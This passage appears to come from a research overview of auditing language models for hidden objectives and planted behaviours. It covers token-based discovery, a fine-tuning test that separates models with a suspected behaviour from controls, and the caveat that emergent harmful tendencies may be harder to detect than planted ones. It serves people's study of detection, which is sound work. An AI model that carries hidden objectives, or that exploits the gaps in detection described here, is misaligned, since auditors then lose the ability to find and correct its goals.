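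Finding these tokens is much easier than finding the objective. The token "chocolate" does not show whether the model likes chocolate, avoids it or believes that someone else likes it. The researchers also already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against. Someone without that list might not recognize "math" or "Tech" as significant, though the researchers counted both as matches. Still, the procedure takes only a single pass over ordinary text, and an auditor could follow up on "chocolate" by asking the model for recipes in which chocolate would be absurd.

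A newer method tests for a suspected behaviour by fine-tuning a model on it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training only 3–25% of the model's parameters. This separated models that already had the behaviour from control models that did not. The auditor must guess the behaviour but needn't know which prompt triggers it, and a company could offer the test without releasing its model's weights. The tests included seven models from *AuditBench* and behaviours that had arisen in public models without anyone planting them.

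The planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a harmful tendency that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Both internal and external methods could therefore succeed less often at finding an objective that nobody intended.
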